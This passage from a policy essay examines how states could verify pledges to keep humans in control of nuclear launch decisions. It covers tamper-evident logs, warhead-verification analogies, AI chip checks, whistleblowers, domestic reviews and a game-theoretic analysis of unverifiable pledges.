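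Some rules avoid the software question. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might also have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Verifying how autonomous an underwater drone is would be very hard, but a rule against putting nuclear warheads on uncrewed submarines and aircraft would be closer to older treaties. Inspectors could check a state's declared vehicles with radiation detectors, though the state could still load warheads onto them in wartime. Russia would probably object to such a rule, because it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

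### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log is a record that nobody can alter without detection. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of that entry. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. A government could send a rival the latest fingerprint every night. The rival could not work out the log's contents from it, but if the government opened the log after an incident, the rival could check that nobody had changed the entries after their fingerprints were sent.

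Such a log could record when an alarm arrived, which readings an officer opened and when the officer confirmed the alarm. The log would expose little until someone opened it, if the government sent the fingerprints at fixed times. Otherwise, their timing could show when the post was busy.

The method protects a record from later changes but does not guarantee that the record is true. A careless crew could open every screen without reading any, or the government could run a second system that left no trace in the log. Governments would also be reluctant to show a rival their nuclear logs after a false alarm, when the logs would be most useful. Logs would work better for the state's own security-cleared investigators, who could open them routinely and compare them with what the officers remember.

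### Lessons from confirming warheads

Weapons inspectors have long faced a conflict between proof and secrecy. To confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but the full measurements could reveal its design.

One solution is to test for a few agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A sealed computer processes the measurements and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. Another is to compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, called a template, and show only whether the two match. Both sides must trust the sealed computer, which is difficult when one of them built it.

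In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a method that never records the secret. Neutrons pass through the object and strike a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a number of counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. This uniform result reveals nothing about the warhead's design, while a fake produces uneven totals. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use with the object and which to use with a genuine reference warhead, so a host that had prepared one set to suit a fake would risk being caught.

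Similar methods could be used to check software while keeping it secret. For a template test, a state could give its rival the fingerprint of an approved program and later show that the installed version has the same one. For an attribute test, a sealed computer could run the secret program on an agreed set of false alarms and show only whether it passed. Cryptographers can also prove that a fixed program gave a particular answer without revealing the program, although this requires a lot of computation for large models.

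Verifying human control differs from verifying warheads in two ways. First, the state will dismantle the same warhead that was tested, but a tested program is only a copy, so the state must still show that its command posts run the same program. Second, there is no template for an attentive officer. A trusted group could conceivably run an attribute test of people by planting false alarms and reporting only whether the crew passed, but someone could secretly warn the crew, as in any other exercise.

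### Checks built into AI chips

Researchers working on possible treaties to limit AI development have proposed several ways for rivals to check each other's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that would keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. This method would reveal more about how the chips were used than any other, but it has unsolved technical problems and depends on suppliers that a rival may not trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident seals and video surveillance of chips as highly feasible within one to five years. It adds that they help detect tampering but do not prevent it.

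Other methods work from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the network connections of an AI cluster and processes the traffic for later checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that an AI chip draws, which shows different patterns for different kinds of work. Its recordings include periods of training hidden inside work that an operator had declared to be ordinary use of a model.

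Some researchers think that checks on hardware could make AI treaties about as manageable as nuclear ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes this view to Baker, who argued in 2023 that verification should focus on inputs such as chips, much as nuclear inspectors focus on uranium and plutonium. This is a reasonable way to limit the training of very large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. But a program that classifies heat sources as missiles or clouds might run on one ordinary computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which assesses ways to enforce AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary processors.

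*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching security processors to AI chips and testing one in every thousand finished devices in detail. This sampling is much more likely to detect cheating on a large scale. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of at least one being sampled would be 63%, compared with 0.1% if the cheat needed only one device for a command post.

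Aarne and Petrie also suggest that two rival blocs that distrust each other could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the processors' outputs did not match. This might be acceptable in a commercial data centre, but in a nuclear command system a rival could make its processor produce a mismatch and so disable the other country's deterrent. No government that wants its weapons to work whenever it gives a valid order would install such a device. A processor that only monitored the system would be less dangerous, but it would still put a rival's hardware in a command post.

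*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the use of such hardware in military systems as more speculative. The hardware could confirm which limits a state had programmed into a drone, for example, but it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody replaced the chip once a war began. The paper also suggests an indirect use that seems more practical, in which the hardware lets a powerful civilian model run only on approved devices in known data centres. This could reassure a rival that that model was not in military use, but not that the armed forces had no other model.

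At best, these checks could show that a command post runs an approved program. They could not distinguish the two posts in the example, because both run one and none of the checks involves observing the officer.

### People who know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes are useful for every part of verification. Here they might provide evidence that machines cannot, because the officers at a careless command post know that it is careless. Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter came from people who had worked on it, such as Yarynich, and not from inspections.

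An officer who talks about nuclear command risks a long prison sentence. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A whistleblower may also disclose more than the public needs to know, and an enemy could use a false whistleblower to spread suspicion. Protected channels to a legislature's intelligence or defence committee would reduce these dangers, but only the officer's own country would learn of the problem.

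Intelligence agencies search for such people and for documents abroad, and they intercept messages. Aarne and Petrie expect the agencies to play a large part in enforcing AI agreements. But a government rarely publishes what its spies find, because that could expose them, so other countries would have to take its accusations largely on trust.

### Checks at home

Domestic reviewers can examine a command post without revealing its secrets to an enemy, so they avoid the worst of the conflict between proof and secrecy. They can run surprise exercises, read the logs and interview crew members in private. They can also ask questions that a foreign inspector could not, such as whether an officer who rejected a warning last year was promoted.

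The United States carried out an independent "fail-safe" review of its nuclear forces in 2022. Su and colleagues recommend that future reviews examine how AI models can fail and how attackers might reach their data. The European Leadership Network wants states to repeat such reviews as the technology changes, and to test whether responsibility remains clear and people can still interrupt an automated process. Repeating the reviews is sensible because findings about this year's software may not apply to next year's. Shanahan also recommends "red teaming", in which specialists try to make a system fail, but points out that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

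Legislatures can order reviews, withhold money and question ministers in public, but they do not always learn much. In 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence was asked in the House of Lords about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It replied that research to identify and reduce the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, but did not say whether any such software was already in use. A small committee with access to secret material could ask how many planted false alarms crews had rejected, and publish only whether the result met a standard set in advance.

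Kimball wants national legislation as well as international agreements, because governments can change their policies and executive orders. But someone would still have to detect breaches of the law. Reviewers may depend for access on the ministry they are investigating, and a ministry that wants a good result can warn the crew about the review.

Rivals will also discount a favourable review, but they should discount it less if the reviewers sometimes publish bad news, because reviewers who approve everything would approve both command posts. Congress's auditor reported publicly in 1981 that NORAD could have prevented some of its false alarms, which made the auditor's later findings more believable. China, Russia and North Korea have no known equivalent. Strong domestic checks could therefore make American nuclear command safer without giving the United States more information about what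 its rivals do. Mennesson and Harjani leave open how to ensure accountability when transparency is so limited, and nobody has an answer for those three countries.

### Why make a pledge that nobody can check?

The US National Security Commission on AI accepted in 2021 that joint promises to let only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons "would not be verifiable", but thought they "could still be stabilizing". Its reasoning, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, is that countries have less incentive to build risky command systems if they are confident others are not building them.

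The commission called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the label undermines its argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check is useless. The argument works if each side prefers to keep humans in control as long as the other does too. In the following invented example, the numbers show how good each outcome is for one state:

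| | Rival keeps humans in control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps humans in control | 4 | 1 |
| State automates | 3 | 2 |

If the state is 40% confident that its rival will keep humans in control, automating looks better, with an average payoff of 2.4 against 2.2. At 60% confidence, human control looks better, with 2.8 against 2.6. A pledge that raised confidence from 40% to 60% would therefore change the state's choice without proving that the rival would keep it. But if automating alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the state would automate at any level of confidence, and the pledge would make no difference.

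Even in the favourable case, it is unclear why the pledge should raise confidence. A state that planned to automate would make the same promise, because it would still want its rival to hold back, which would give it a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Something else must make the pledge credible, and the best candidate is self-interest.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never let a machine make the most important decision of their lives. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily on human control because neither had ever considered giving it up, and such a pledge needs little verification because each leader would keep it anyway. Leaders who don't intend to automate the decision lose nothing by making the pledge, and it can still be useful because a government may wrongly assume that its rival has linked its warning systems directly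 to launch. Shanahan thinks that the mere perception of less human oversight could be destabilising.

The history of Perimeter mostly supports this argument, since Soviet leaders reportedly rejected a fully automatic version. But the version they approved automated almost everything before the last decision, and the argument from self-interest is much weaker for those earlier steps.

Critics of unverified pledges can accept that leaders want to keep the launch decision and still object that this protects only the part of human control that was least in danger. Leaders have no comparable reason to notice when officers stop checking a warning program, or when a filter starts to discard readings that nobody has seen. Each change saves time or money and leaves the leader formally in charge. The armed forces also have a strong incentive to process information faster than their rivals. States therefore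 have their own reasons to keep the narrow promise about the launch decision, but verification is needed most for the broader promise to control the actions that inform it.

A pledge can also make people less careful. Su and colleagues cite experts who think that without benchmarks and rules, such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". A December 2024 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, warned that there would be no simple way to check the commitments even if every nuclear-armed state made them. According to ORF, countries without nuclear weapons that favour disarmament argue that the difficulty of verifying how far AI has spread in nuclear systems makes rivals more suspicious of one another, and so more likely to arm.

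This reply is convincing about the broader promise, but it does not justify withholding the narrow one. A state is unlikely to switch off its radars because a rival has promised human control, so any false comfort the pledge gives other states should do limited harm. False comfort could do more harm at home if ministers answer every question about AI by repeating the pledge. Legislators could respond by asking when a crew last rejected a false alarm planted as a test, and how long the crew took to reject it.
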